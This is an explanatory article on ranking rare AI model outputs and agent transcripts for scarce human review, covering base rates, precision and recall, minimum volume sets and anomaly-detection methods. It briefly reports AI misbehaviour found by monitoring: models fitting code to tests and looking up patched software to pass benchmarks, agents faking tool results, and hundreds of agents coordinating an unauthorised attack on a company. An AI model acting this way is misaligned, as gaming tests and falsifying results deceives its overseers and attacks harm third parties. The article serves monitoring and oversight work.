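# Choosing which unusual model outputs people should review when review time is scarce

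## The review problem and its basic quantities

AI systems produce far more text than people can read. The organizations that run or test them usually keep all of it, including single answers to questions and transcripts of whole interactions. A transcript contains every message, every tool call (a command the model sends to a search engine, a terminal or another program) and every result. Most outputs don't need expert review, but a few do, for example because they contain a dangerous mistake or a behavior that nobody has described before. Since experts are scarce, some procedure has to choose which outputs they see.

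The procedure nearly always has the same form. A program scores each output, and sorting by score produces a review list, which is the chosen outputs in the order people will read them. Reviewers start at the top and stop when they have used up the review budget, which is the number of outputs, or hours of expert time, that the organization can devote to review in a given period. The cutoff is the place in the ranking where they stop.

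A score can be as crude as a keyword match. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) searched transcripts for words like "sorry" and "dangerous" to find cases where a model had refused a task. The search found a few but missed refusals worded differently. A score can also come from a judge, a second language model that rates the output for risk or quality.

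### How much there is to read

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the standards agency NIST, evaluates AI agents. In December 2025 it described how it looks for cheating in the transcripts of its own tests. Reading the transcripts by hand took too long, and spot checks can miss behavior as rare as cheating, so CAISI built a tool that uses language models to flag suspect passages by message number. People then check the flags. On 498 coding tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, which each model attempted once, CAISI found five where OpenAI's o4-mini had passed by fitting its code to the tests, and two where o3 had looked up the later, repaired version of the software. People confirmed every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported, but the tool may have missed others, so these counts are minimums. The counts are also for 2025 models, and later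 models may cheat at quite different rates.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent AI evaluator METR, covers a much larger set of outputs. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation on a hacking benchmark, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the company Hugging Face. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI to investigate, with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one).

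No person read most of that text. The researchers had an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, search the whole set twelve times, each time for one kind of behavior, and rate every relevant entry from 1 to 5 for importance. Analysis agents built on the same model then read the top-rated entries and random subsamples, and wrote reports. Across the investigation, such agents produced well over a thousand pages. The researchers read many of the board messages, as well as transcript excerpts that an agent had usually selected. They did not have time to read and use much of the analysis from three of the twelve searches. METR counts this dependence on agents as a limitation because the agents made errors that the researchers did not catch for some time.

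An earlier selection error was harder to detect because even a careful reading of the selected transcripts could not have revealed it. For its first two visits, METR worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test that set, METR drew 100 board messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and METR could trace only three of those to a transcript in the set. In a larger check, OpenAI estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of agent activity. OpenAI then supplied a broader set, and when METR repeated the test, it could attribute 99 of 100 messages to agents in the new set.

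Ordinary transcripts are shorter, but they still take hours to read. The failed runs of web-search agents in *SearchAuditor* (2026) average 73.1 messages and 65,100 tokens, which is about 49,000 words, or over three hours at normal reading speed. For that paper, a model first proposed where the error might be, and an annotator checked each proposal against the record. People do sometimes read every transcript. For *$R^3$-Bench* (2026), ten annotators read 18,000 transcripts line by line, 1,800 each. But that research corpus had a fixed size, while a system in daily use keeps producing new transcripts.

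### Rare, wrong, and worth a review

A score can represent how rare an output is, how likely it is to be wrong or harmful, or how much it is worth reviewing, and these are easy to confuse. An anomaly score measures rarity under some formal definition of what counts as unusual. One such definition uses the minimum volume set, the smallest region of the data space that holds a chosen share of the data. Whether an output is wrong or harmful depends on its content, and the value of reviewing it also depends on what the expert could do about it and how long it takes to read.

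Rarity is an unreliable sign of error. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?*, warn that an extreme response time or number of tool calls may have nothing to do with quality. Metzger (2026), in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, had three language models translate 15,493 passages from Pali, the language of the Theravada Buddhist canon, and scored each source passage for how rare its words and phrasing were. The models failed more often on rare passages, but rarity alone missed many errors because all three translations of a passage share the same rarity score, even though only one of them may be wrong.

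Reviewing wrong outputs can also be a poor use of an expert's time. On a set of 40 hacking challenges, CAISI found that every model tried at least once to guess the secret string that proves a solution, and some did so in most of their attempts. No guess succeeded. An evaluator checking whether the test scores are valid gains little from reading each additional failed guess, while someone studying the inclination to cheat might want a good sample of them. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues more generally that review priority should depend on wrongness, impact, cost and whether a reviewer can intervene.

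A utility label is an expert's verdict on whether a reviewed output was worth the time. High-utility anomalies are outputs that are both statistically rare and worth the time to review, and a good list should put them at the top.

### Base rate, precision and recall

The base rate is the share of all outputs that deserve an expert's attention. It depends on what reviewers are looking for as much as on the set of outputs. In METR's investigation, roughly 58% of the agents on the board joined the attack, at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (7%) contained faked tool results, and a search for agents that considered alerting a human found between three and six examples. Reading transcripts at random would have worked well for finding attackers but would have been close to useless for finding agents that considered alerting a human.

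If people will read the first k outputs on a list, two quantities measure how good the list is. Precision at k is r/k, where r is the number of those k outputs that deserve attention. Recall at k is r/R, where R is the number of deserving outputs in the whole pile. Reviewers notice low precision because they spend time on outputs that don't deserve it, but they don't see low recall because the missed cases are below the cutoff.

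The baseline for any selection method is random choice, which finds, on average, 10% of what matters when people read 10% of the outputs. In Metzger's translations, the 10% that a panel of stronger models had scored as riskiest contained 81.6% of the major errors. Models had also labeled those errors, but the scores were still the best signal when tested against 500 items that Metzger judged himself. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested ways of routing financial answers from small open models to reviewers. With a budget of 20% of the answers, selection by scores based only on the model's output caught between 7% and 25% of the model's confident errors. The low end is well below the 20% that a random draw would be expected to catch. Probes, which are classifiers that use the model's internal states, caught 26% to 40%.

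Review budgets of 10% or 20% are large. For 100,000 transcripts, a 10% budget would mean reading 10,000 of them, and high recall at that budget is not evidence about recall within the first 200.

Many monitoring systems flag every output whose score exceeds a threshold, rather than the k highest-scoring outputs. The workload then depends on how many outputs exceed the threshold, whereas a top-k rule fixes the workload and lets the cutoff score vary. Thresholds work well when they produce few flags. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding transcripts over five months and got about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, which a staffed team can review. When the base rate is low, a slightly less accurate detector produces far more flags than the team can handle.

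Security researchers have known this for a long time. In 2000, Stefan Axelsson argued that intrusion detection needs a very low rate of false alarms. He gave the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a test that gives a false positive for 1% of healthy people. Even if the test catches every sick person, only about one positive result in a hundred is real. Erbacher (2022) revisits Axelsson's paper in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* and complains that the field still does not grasp how low the false alarm rate must be. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), which describes a detector for malicious computer commands, repeats the example because the detector's developers got far more false positives than they had expected.

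### A worked example

The same arithmetic applies to model outputs. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 transcripts deserve attention, a base rate of 0.1%, and that the budget allows 200 reviews. At three hours each, those reviews would take one person fifteen working weeks.

Random reading finds 200 × 0.001 = 0.2 deserving transcripts on average. In four periods out of five the reviewers would find nothing.

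A detector that catches 80% of the deserving transcripts and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 80 of the 100 deserving transcripts and 999 of the other 99,900. Of these 1,079 flagged transcripts, 7.4% deserve review. Reading them all would take one person more than a year and a half, so the team reads 200. If the detector outputs only yes or no, the team has no basis for choosing among the flagged transcripts, and 200 random picks from them would find about 15 deserving ones. That is about 74 times as many as 200 random picks from all the transcripts would find, but it leaves 65 correctly flagged transcripts unread.

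| Use of the 200 reviews | Deserving transcripts found | Precision at 200 | Recall at 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random picks from all 100,000 | 0.2 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Random picks from the 1,079 flagged | 14.8 | 7.4% | 14.8% |
| Flagged set in order, deserving ones first | 80 | 40% | 80% |
| Flagged set in order, deserving ones last | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The last three rows use the same detector, with the same catch rate and false positive rate. Only the order of the flagged transcripts differs, yet the yield ranges from 0 to 80. One solution is a far stricter detector. With a false positive rate of 0.1% and the same catch rate, it would flag about 180 transcripts, few enough to review within the budget. The other is a graded score that ranks the flagged transcripts well. CAISI gets something similar by pooling the verdicts of several reviewer models, which gives a more graded measure of confidence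 than one model's yes or no.

Average measures of quality can be high even when the ranking is poor near the top. The detector in the example classifies 98.98% of all transcripts correctly, but a detector that never flags anything classifies 99.9% correctly. The area under the ROC curve, a more respected measure, is the probability that a randomly chosen deserving output scores higher than a randomly chosen undeserving one. Suppose a ranking puts 200 harmless oddities first, then all 100 deserving transcripts, then everything else. Its area under the curve is a nearly perfect 0.998, but the team would find no deserving transcripts in the 200 it has time to read.

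### Finding cases and producing labels

So far we have counted a review as a success only if the reviewer finds something. But a review also produces a label, and labels improve the next list of outputs to review. CAISI recommends storing the verdicts from human review so that evaluators can reuse them to check their tools.

The two purposes can conflict. To find cases now, reviewers should read the outputs most likely to matter, but a case that everyone could have predicted teaches them little. CAISI improved its detection rules by looking at transcripts on which its reviewer models disagreed. Early on, it preferred "overzealous" models that flagged too much, because it is easier to remove false alarms later than to find a kind of behavior that was never flagged. Husain and Shankar point out that a classifier favors the kinds of problems it can already detect, so a team that reads only the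 top of its list will collect more and more labels for those same problems. Other problems can escape notice, as when METR's early sweep for deception missed faked tool results. The researchers found these in follow-up analysis and only then added a sweep for transcript tampering, which led them to the 96 cases.

Suppose the team in the example moves 20 of its 200 reviews from the flagged set to a random share, meaning reviews given to outputs picked by chance with known probabilities. On average, it loses about 1.5 transcripts that deserve attention from the flagged set and gains 0.02 from the random share. The random share lets the team see a few of the 98,921 transcripts that the detector did not flag, but only 20 of those deserve attention, so twenty readings will almost certainly miss them all.

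## Minimum volume sets and scores for rarity

An output is rare if few other outputs resemble it, so judging rarity requires choosing which outputs to compare it with and how to compare them. Counting exact duplicates doesn't help, since almost every long transcript is unique. The minimum volume set makes this idea of rarity precise.

### The smallest region that holds most of the data

Picture each output as a point in a space with one coordinate for each measured property, such as its length or its number of tool calls. Write P(A) for the probability that an output falls in region A, and V(A) for the region's volume. For a chosen share β, the minimum volume set is

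$$A_\beta = \arg\min_A \{\, V(A) : P(A) \ge \beta \,\}$$

A minimum volume set is the smallest region, by volume, that holds at least a share β of the outputs. Outputs outside it count as anomalies. For example, Davenport, Baraniuk and Scott note in *Learning Minimum Volume Sets with Support Vector Machines* that the sets are ellipsoids when the data follow a bell curve in several dimensions.

A minimum volume set normally covers the places where the density, meaning probability per unit of volume, is high. If a region includes a sparse patch and leaves out a dense patch with the same probability, swapping them shrinks the region without changing its total probability, because the dense patch takes up less volume. The region is smallest only when no such swap is possible, and it then consists of all the places where the density exceeds some level.

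A team with enough time for B reviews of N outputs can set β = 1 − B/N, so 200 reviews of 10,000 outputs give β = 0.98. Davenport and colleagues interpret 1 − β as the false alarm rate that the user will accept on data known to be normal. A review team rarely has such data, and usually searches for unusual outputs in the same set that it uses as the standard of comparison.

Suppose the space has five cells, with constant density inside each.

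| Cell | Probability | Volume | Density | Outputs out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 | 4,000 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 | 3,000 |
| C | 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 2,000 |
| D | 0.08 | 4 | 0.02 | 800 |
| E | 0.02 | 8 | 0.0025 | 200 |

For β = 0.90, the set can leave out at most 0.10 of the probability. Leaving out D and E gives a volume of 4, compared with 8 for leaving out only E and 12 for leaving out only D, so the minimum volume set is A, B and C. For β = 0.98, the set can leave out only E, so it is A, B, C and D, with a volume of 8. E contains 200 outputs, which is exactly the budget.

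From lowest density to highest, the cells are E, D, C, B, A. Ranking by probability gives the same order here only because of how the example divides the space. If we cut A into 40 equal pieces, each would have a probability of 0.01, less than E's, although outputs in A would still have many close neighbors. Dividing each probability by the cell's volume removes this effect.

With a budget of 500, reviewers would read all of E and 300 of the 800 outputs in D. They can't use density to choose those 300, because it is the same everywhere in D. Theoretical papers usually rule out such ties by assuming that the density has no flat spots.

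One reason to keep the unreviewed region small is to limit the chance that an anomaly falls inside it. If the density of anomalies never exceeds some constant C, this chance is at most C times the region's volume. Hero's *Geometric entropy minimization (GEM) for anomaly detection and localization* gives a stronger result for anomalies spread uniformly over the whole space. In that case, no test with the same false alarm rate detects more anomalies than the one that flags everything outside the minimum volume set.

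In the example, the set for β = 0.98 takes up 8 of the 16 units of volume, so half of uniformly spread anomalies fall outside it. If 1% of outputs were such anomalies, the rule would flag 0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 2.48% of outputs, and about a fifth of the flagged ones would be anomalies. This guarantee doesn't cover faults that cluster, and a model with a particular weakness will probably produce many similar faults.

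### Estimating the set from a sample

In practice nobody knows the true probabilities, so a program has to estimate the set, or at least the ranking, from the outputs themselves.

The most direct way to find rare outputs is to estimate the density and mark the outputs where it is lowest. A histogram does this by counting points in cells, but the number of cells quickly outgrows the data. With six features and ten intervals per feature, there are a million cells, and 10,000 outputs leave at least 99% of them empty. A kernel density estimate instead places a smooth bump on every data point and adds up the bumps. Davenport and colleagues tried one on five small benchmark datasets. It did fairly well on the dataset with two features but wasn't competitive on the other four, which had between 5 and 20 features.

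**One-class support vector machines**, which Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues proposed in 1999, look for the boundary of the set without estimating the density everywhere. They use a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that is close to 1 for similar points and close to 0 for distant ones. The kernel implicitly places the data in a space with many more dimensions, where training finds a flat boundary that separates most of the points from the origin by as wide a margin as possible. In the original space, that boundary can curve around the data. The score of a new point x is a weighted sum of its similarities to some of the training points, minus a constant. The point is inside the set if its score is positive and outside if it is negative.

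The user has to choose how quickly similarity falls with distance and how many training points may lie outside the boundary. If similarity falls too quickly, the boundary splits into separate pieces around single points, and if it falls too slowly, the boundary encloses a lot of empty space. Many settings produce a region with the required probability, so Davenport and colleagues pick the setting whose region has the smallest volume. They estimate the volume by scattering random points over the space and counting how many land inside the region.

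**The two-class method.** Here the random points become training data:

1. Label every real output "real".
2. Draw artificial points uniformly from a box that contains the data, and label them "artificial".
3. Train an ordinary classifier to tell the two apart, with the constraint that it may misclassify at most a share 1 − β of the real outputs.
4. Among the classifiers that meet the constraint, keep the one that mistakes the fewest artificial points for real ones.

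The region that the classifier labels "real" is the estimate of the minimum volume set. This works because each region's share of the artificial points equals its share of the volume. In the five-cell example, if there were 1,600 artificial points, about 100 would fall in A, 100 in B, 200 in C, 400 in D and 800 in E. The ratios of real to artificial points would then be 40, 30, 10, 2 and 0.25, which rank the cells in the same order as density does.

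With many features, most artificial points land far from any data. If the data fill half the range of each of 20 features, they may occupy only about a millionth of the box. Artificial points far from the data are easy to recognize, so a classifier learns little from them. Davenport and colleagues therefore also drew artificial points from small spheres around the real ones. They scored methods on a measure that combines volume with a penalty for missing the target probability. The two-class method then scored better than every one-class variant on four of the five datasets. On the fifth, the results were nearly equal.

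On the two-feature dataset, the one-class method's sets also held too little of the data, about 81% on average instead of the intended 90%. For 10,000 outputs, that would mean about 1,900 flags instead of 1,000. A team that reads the 200 lowest-scoring outputs avoids this problem, but badly chosen settings can also cause the method to rank the outputs badly.

**Nearest-neighbor graphs.** Outputs in dense regions have closer neighbors than outputs in sparse regions. Geometric entropy minimization (GEM) uses this to find anomalies without estimating a density. For any group of outputs, it connects each one to its k nearest neighbors within the group and adds up the lengths of the connections. Among all groups of K outputs drawn from the n available, GEM keeps the group with the smallest total and treats the remaining outputs as anomalies.

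Suppose five outputs are at positions 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 on a line, with k = 1 and K = 4. Without the output at 10, each of the other four has a neighbor at distance 1, so the nearest-neighbor distances total 4. Dropping any other output instead makes the total at least 10. GEM therefore keeps the first four. Hero shows that as the sample grows with K/n fixed, the kept points converge to the minimum volume set. GEM is named for Rényi entropy, a measure of spread that the minimum volume set also minimizes.

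An exact search is infeasible for realistic numbers of outputs, because there are more than 10^400 ways to choose 9,800 outputs from 10,000. Hero's practical version removes one output at a time and records how much shorter the graph becomes. The new output counts as an anomaly if removing it shortens the graph more than removing any other output does. In the example, removing the output at 10 shortens the graph from 11 to 4, while removing any other output shortens it by at most 1.

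The drawback of this shortcut is that the size of the reference sample fixes the false alarm rate at about 1/(n + 1). As Sricharan and Hero, in *Efficient anomaly detection using bipartite k-NN graphs*, point out, a user who wants a higher rate has to throw data away. At 2%, only 49 reference outputs would remain. Their alternative works as follows:

1. Split the reference outputs into two groups. In their simulation, the groups had 100 and 900 points.
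2. For each point in the small group, measure the distance to its kth nearest neighbor in the large group, and store it. (The general version adds up several such distances.)
3. For each new output, measure the same distance to the large group.
4. Compute the share of stored distances that are at least as long as the new one. A small share means that the output is unusual.

The share in the last step is an estimated p-value, the probability that a normal output would look at least this unusual. The method is fast because the stored distances never change. The leave-one-out version took an average of 60 milliseconds per test point, while the new one processed all 500 test points together in 97 milliseconds. With only 100 stored distances, the p-values come in steps of 0.01, so a cutoff at 2% depends on the two most isolated reference points. A team with limited review time can sort by the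 distance itself, which doesn't come in steps.

### A full ranking, and how to compare rankings without labels

As β rises, the minimum volume set grows outward from the densest regions, and each set contains the smaller ones. A team can therefore rank outputs by the β at which they first enter the set and review the last to enter first, without estimating a separate set for every possible budget.

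Root, Saligrama and Qian (2018) express this with the p-value in *Learning Minimum Volume Sets and Anomaly Detectors from KNN Graphs*. When anomalies are uniform, p(x) is the total probability of all places whose density is no higher than at x. In the five-cell example, it is 0.02 for E, 0.10 for D, 0.30 for C, 0.60 for B and 1 for A. The outputs with p(x) of at least α make up the minimum volume set for β = 1 − α, so a single sort by p-value gives the right list for every budget. Root and colleagues estimate p from nearest-neighbor distances, then train a simpler model to reproduce the order so that scoring new data takes less computation.

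Two detectors will usually rank outputs differently, and mass-volume curves can be used to compare the rankings before experts review any outputs. For each share of the data, a ranking's curve gives the volume of the region it treats as most normal that contains that share. Limnios, Noiry and Clémençon (2021) explain in *Learning to Rank Anomalies* that a lower curve is better because ranking by the true density gives the lowest possible curve at every share.

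Suppose a second detector wrongly ranks D as more normal than C. Both rankings need a volume of 2 to hold the 70% of outputs in A and B. To hold 90%, the correct ranking needs a volume of 4, while the second needs 7.2 because it includes all of D before any of C. The curves meet again at 98%, since both detectors rank E last. A team with 200 reviews would get the same list from either detector, so for a small budget, only the end of the curve near 100% matters.

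Limnios and colleagues also summarize the curve by the area under it. If volume is measured as a share of the whole space, this area is the probability that a uniformly drawn artificial point ranks as more normal than a randomly chosen real output. The area is about 0.12 for the correct ranking in the example and 0.16 for the one with C and D swapped. Estimating it requires only real outputs and artificial points. However, the area measures just how closely a ranking follows the density, so a ranking that put every dangerous transcript first could easily have a worse curve than one that put harmless oddities first.

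### Turning a transcript into a point

All of these methods work on numbers, but a transcript is text. One option is to compute features, such as the number of messages, the share of tool calls that failed, or the time taken. Features make it easy to see why an output scored as rare, but they capture only what someone thought to measure. A transcript with faked tool results, like those METR found, could have ordinary values for all of these features.

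The other option is an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that a neural network computes from the text so that similar texts lie close together. An embedding doesn't require a list of suspected problems, but texts often lie close together because they share a subject. A correct answer about an obscure topic may look rarer than an answer that gives the wrong dose of a common drug, because changing one digit barely changes the embedding. Combining the embeddings of a long transcript's passages into one can also hide a single strange step.

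**Volume depends on the coordinates.** Suppose that 1% of transcripts have between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens and 2% have between 100,000 and 200,000. Measured in tokens, the long band is 100 times as wide but holds only twice as many transcripts, so its density is a fiftieth of the short band's and long transcripts look far rarer. On a logarithmic scale, both bands are one doubling wide, so the short band has half the density of the long one and short transcripts look rarer.

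Changing a feature's units, such as from seconds to milliseconds, multiplies every volume by the same factor, so the true minimum volume set stays the same. The estimates can still change, because a feature with large numbers dominates the distances between points. Teams therefore need to decide how much weight to give each feature, even when they use a method that is said to have no settings.

Davenport and colleagues treat the measure of volume as a prior, an assumption about where anomalies lie before anyone has seen one. Ranking by density amounts to assuming that anomalies are uniformly distributed in the chosen coordinates. Root and colleagues allow other assumptions by replacing the uniform density with any density f₁ for the anomalies and ranking by f₁/f₀, where f₀ is the density of normal data. That ratio stays the same when the coordinates change, because both densities change by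 the same factor, but choosing f₁ requires knowing what the anomalies look like.

**More dimensions weaken the estimates.** With T reference points in d dimensions, Sricharan and Hero find that the mean squared error of their p-values shrinks in proportion to T^(−2/(2+d)), so adding reference points reduces the error more slowly when d is larger. Hero lists high-dimensional data among the strengths of GEM, but because the computing time grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions. *Online Nonparametric Anomaly Detection based on Geometric Entropy Minimization* (2017) also describes the method as very effective on such data.

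In two dimensions, 10,000 reference points bring that factor down to 0.01. In ten dimensions, reaching 0.01 takes a trillion points. In 1,000 dimensions, a modest size for an embedding, 10,000 points bring it down only to 0.98, which hardly reduces the error. These figures leave out constant factors and assume that the data fill the whole space. Embeddings of real text may lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions, in which case neighbor distances could work much better than the formula predicts. The experiments on these estimators didn't test this, since they used simulated points and small tables of measurements. Sricharan and Hero's real datasets, for example, had between 3 and 10 features.

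**A frequent fault looks normal.** If a model makes the same mistake in thousands of answers, those answers have many close neighbors and lie deep inside the minimum volume set. In the five-cell example, a fault in half of the outputs in A would spoil 2,000 answers, and a reviewer who started with the lowest-density outputs would reach the first of them only after 6,000 reviews. This happened in practice in METR's investigation, where most of the agents on the message board joined the attack, so joining was the normal behavior in that set. Comparing new outputs with a reference set from before the fault appeared can expose it, because the reference set lacks the dense cluster. If the fault is already in the reference data, a better density estimate will not help.

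### How well rarity predicts usefulness

The benchmarks of Davenport and colleagues show how much the value of rarity varies. For each two-class dataset, they trained a detector on one class as the normal data and counted how many members of the other class it missed because they fell inside the estimated set. For comparison, they also trained a classifier on both classes. They set a target false alarm rate of 10% for both methods, and the actual rates ranged from 6% to 13%.

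| Dataset | Features | Missed using rarity alone | Missed using labeled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ringnorm | 20 | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| thyroid | 5 | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| banana | 2 | 19.3% | 12.4% |
| heart | 13 | 60.7% | 23.1% |
| breast-cancer | 9 | 77.3% | 68.9% |

On two datasets, scoring by rarity alone worked nearly as well as training with labels. On the heart data, it missed more than half of the other class, although a classifier trained with labels could find most of it. A user with only the normal data could not have known which result to expect.

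These tests treat the class as the truth and don't measure whether a person would want to see the case. Hauskrecht, Valko and colleagues (2010) asked physicians about this in *Conditional Outlier Detection for Clinical Alerting*. They searched the records of 4,486 heart surgery patients for unusual decisions about laboratory tests and drugs. For example, when a patient on the blood thinner heparin has a falling platelet count, physicians typically order a test for a dangerous reaction to the drug, so the absence of that order is an anomaly.

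For each type of decision, a model trained on past patients estimated the probability of decision y given the patient's condition x. The anomaly score was 1 − P(y | x). Since a patient's condition can change during the day, the program computed the score for the conditions before and after the decision and kept the lower one, so a decision scored high only if it was unusual for both conditions.

The researchers chose 222 alerts, and 15 physicians judged them in groups of three. An alert counted as useful if at least two of the three physicians found it useful, and 121 alerts met that standard. The share of useful alerts was 19% among those with the lowest scores and 72% among those with the highest. The group's later studies had similar results. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2012) reports rates from 25% to 66%, with the highest for the strongest outliers. In *Data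 driven identification of unusual clinical actions in the ICU*, 52% of alerts were useful overall, with 66% for laboratory orders and 44% for drug orders. The estimated workload was 0.55 to 0.95 alerts per patient per day, or about 11 to 19 a day in a unit with 20 patients.

Rarity predicted usefulness, but only modestly. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.64, while a random order would give 0.5. That can be good enough when half the candidates are useful, but not when very few are. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 transcripts deserve attention and that a score ranks them with the same area under the curve. If the scores of the deserving transcripts and the rest follow bell curves of the same width, reviewing the 200 top-ranked transcripts would find about 0.6 deserving ones on average, compared with 0.2 for 200 chosen at random.

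The 222 alerts were also a favorable sample. The researchers excluded many models because they didn't predict decisions well enough, then selected the alerts from 3,768 strong candidates. The physicians judged only alerts, so we can't tell from the study how many errors were so common that they looked normal.

The result may also not apply to minimum volume sets because Hauskrecht and colleagues measured how unusual a decision was for a particular patient, while a minimum volume set measures how unusual a point is overall. Valko (2011), in *Adaptive Graph-Based Algorithms for Conditional Anomaly Detection and Semi-Supervised Learning*, explains that ordinary anomaly detection would mostly find unusual patients, such as those with rare diseases, even if their treatment was correct. He also tested one-class support vector machines on the same expert judgments, with a separate machine for each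 possible decision. Their area under the curve stayed below 0.55, barely better than chance. He trained the methods in this comparison on samples of only 200 examples, so larger samples might have helped. Still, the gap suggests that much of the useful signal came from taking the patient's condition into account.

For model outputs, the equivalent would be to score how unusual a response is for the task the model received. A strange answer to an ordinary request would then score high, but a strange request wouldn't raise the score of an ordinary answer. This requires enough comparable tasks to learn what a normal response looks like, and those are easier to find for a customer service system than for open-ended research agents.

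Even a perfect conditional score would not identify which anomalies are worth reviewing. Valko notes that a missing order for a vitamin or a routine laboratory test may be a strong statistical anomaly and still not deserve a physician's attention. More patient records would only confirm that the omission is rare. The system would still need utility labels from people who have looked at such cases to treat the omission as unimportant.

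## Separating useful anomalies from merely rare ones

On the one night a month when an organization backs up its files to another machine, its network traffic rises far above normal. *Latent Laplacian Maximum Entropy Discrimination for Detection of High-Utility Anomalies* (Hou, Sricharan and Hero, 2017) uses routine backups as its example of an anomaly that a statistical detector reports but that doesn't interest the expert. The missing vitamin order in a hospital is the same kind of anomaly.

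The simplest remedy is a rule that ignores traffic to the backup server. Rules work for harmless oddities the team already knows about, but a broad rule can also hide something serious. A thief copying a company's files at night also produces a large, unusual transfer. Both events are rare, so the team needs an expert's labels to tell them apart.

Those labels hold only for a particular expert and purpose. *SNAD* (2026) notes that a supernova specialist may overlook an odd feature in the brightness record of a Cepheid, a type of pulsating star, that a Cepheid expert would recognize immediately. The purpose matters too, since a project may want to find stellar flares in a given dataset even though astronomers know them well.

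### Two stages or one

The usual way to combine rarity with labels has two stages. A detector first picks out the anomalies, then a classifier trained on the expert's labels sorts them into useful and useless. *CORTEX* (2025) describes a second stage for security alerts, built from language model agents. One agent decides which checks an alert needs, others gather evidence, and a final agent writes a report that marks the alert as actionable or not. One of the non-actionable categories is "benign positive", which would normally include an alert about a monthly backup.

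A second-stage classifier can't recover useful outputs that the first-stage detector missed. If the detector catches 60% of the useful outputs and the classifier recognizes 90% of those, the team finds 54% of all useful outputs. Even a perfect classifier would find only 60%. The team can set the detector to flag more outputs, but then more ordinary outputs reach the classifier, which will misclassify some of them as useful.

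The labels could have helped the detector too. If an expert has marked an output as useful, similar outputs are worth a closer look even if their rarity scores are ordinary. In a two-stage system, this information comes too late for the detector to use. Joint estimation repeats both stages several times, using the results of each to correct the other.

### How LatLapMED works

Hou and colleagues' joint method, LatLapMED, assumes that only rare points can have high utility.

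The method gives each point i two variables. The variable η_i is 1 if the point is an anomaly and 0 if it is ordinary, and nobody observes it directly. The label y_i is 1 if the point is useful and −1 if it isn't, and an expert has supplied it for a small number l of the n points. Hou and colleagues assume that every labeled point is an anomaly, even those labeled −1. A typical point labeled −1 would be a backup.

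The user supplies the data, the labels and several settings.

| Setting | Meaning | Value in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| φ | Share of points to treat as anomalies | 0.05, or varied |
| k | Number of neighbors used to judge rarity | 10 |
| ρ | How clearly useful a neighbor must look before it counts | 1 |
| C | How heavily errors on labeled points count | 50 |
| β | How strongly similar anomalies must receive similar scores | Computed from C and the numbers of labels and anomalies |

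The method then alternates between finding the anomalies and drawing a boundary among them. This is a form of the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, which estimates hidden variables, refits a model using those estimates, and repeats.

**Finding the anomalies.** The first pass is ordinary geometric entropy minimization, which uses each point's k nearest neighbors to estimate the minimum volume set. In later passes, the length of the edge from point i to its neighbor j is

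$$e_{ij} = \lVert X_i - X_j\rVert + p_j, \qquad p_j = \begin{cases} \hat d_j & \text{when } y_j = 1 \text{ or } \hat d_j > \rho\\[2pt] 0 & \text{in all other cases.} \end{cases}$$

X_i and X_j are the positions of the two points, so the first term is the ordinary distance between them. The second term, p_j, is a penalty based on d̂_j, the previous pass's estimate of the neighbor's signed distance from the boundary between useful and useless anomalies. This distance is positive on the useful side. The penalty applies if d̂_j is greater than ρ or if an expert has labeled the neighbor useful.

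Lengthening the edge makes point i look more isolated than it is, so the minimum volume set tends to leave out points whose neighbors look useful. This bias is deliberate, because missing a useful point does much more harm than missing a backup. Reviewers never see the points inside the set, which is where the team wants backups to stay.

The two terms in the formula have different units. The first depends on how the user scales the features, while the second uses a scale on which the classifier's margin is 1. A penalty of 1.5 changes almost nothing if typical distances between points are around 100, but it overwhelms the distances if they are around 0.01. Also, when the boundary puts a point labeled useful on the wrong side, that point's d̂ is negative, which oddly shortens the edges leading to it.

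**Fitting the boundary.** The next step looks only at the current anomalies. It finds a function f that should be positive for useful anomalies and negative for the others. Apart from a small correction term and a constant offset, f minimizes

$$\tfrac12\lVert f\rVert^2 \;+\; C\sum_{i=1}^{l}\max\bigl(0,\;1-y_i f(X_i)\bigr)\;+\;\beta\, f^{\top}\mathcal L_\eta f .$$

The first term favors a simple boundary with a wide margin. The second penalizes labeled points that fall on the wrong side or inside the margin. Together they form the objective of a standard two-class support vector machine.

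The third term brings in the unlabeled anomalies. The matrix 𝓛_η is a graph Laplacian, which represents a network linking each anomaly to its nearest neighbors, with stronger links between closer points. In its simplest form, the term adds up w_ij(f_i − f_j)² over all linked pairs, where w_ij is the strength of the link and f_i and f_j are the two anomalies' scores. It therefore heavily penalizes a function that gives very different scores to two strongly linked anomalies.

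Suppose an unlabeled anomaly has a link of strength 0.9 to an anomaly scored 1 and a link of strength 0.1 to one scored −1. The third term alone is smallest at the score f that minimizes 0.9(1 − f)² + 0.1(−1 − f)², which is f = 0.8. The unlabeled anomaly's score is therefore close to that of the anomaly it is strongly linked to, and it can in turn affect the scores of other anomalies linked to it. A few dozen labels can affect hundreds of anomalies this way, but a wrong label also affects more than one.

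The method's name comes from maximum entropy discrimination, the theory behind this step. The theory finds the probability distribution over boundaries that is as close as possible to an initial distribution while separating the labeled points well on average. The method then uses the most probable boundary in that distribution.

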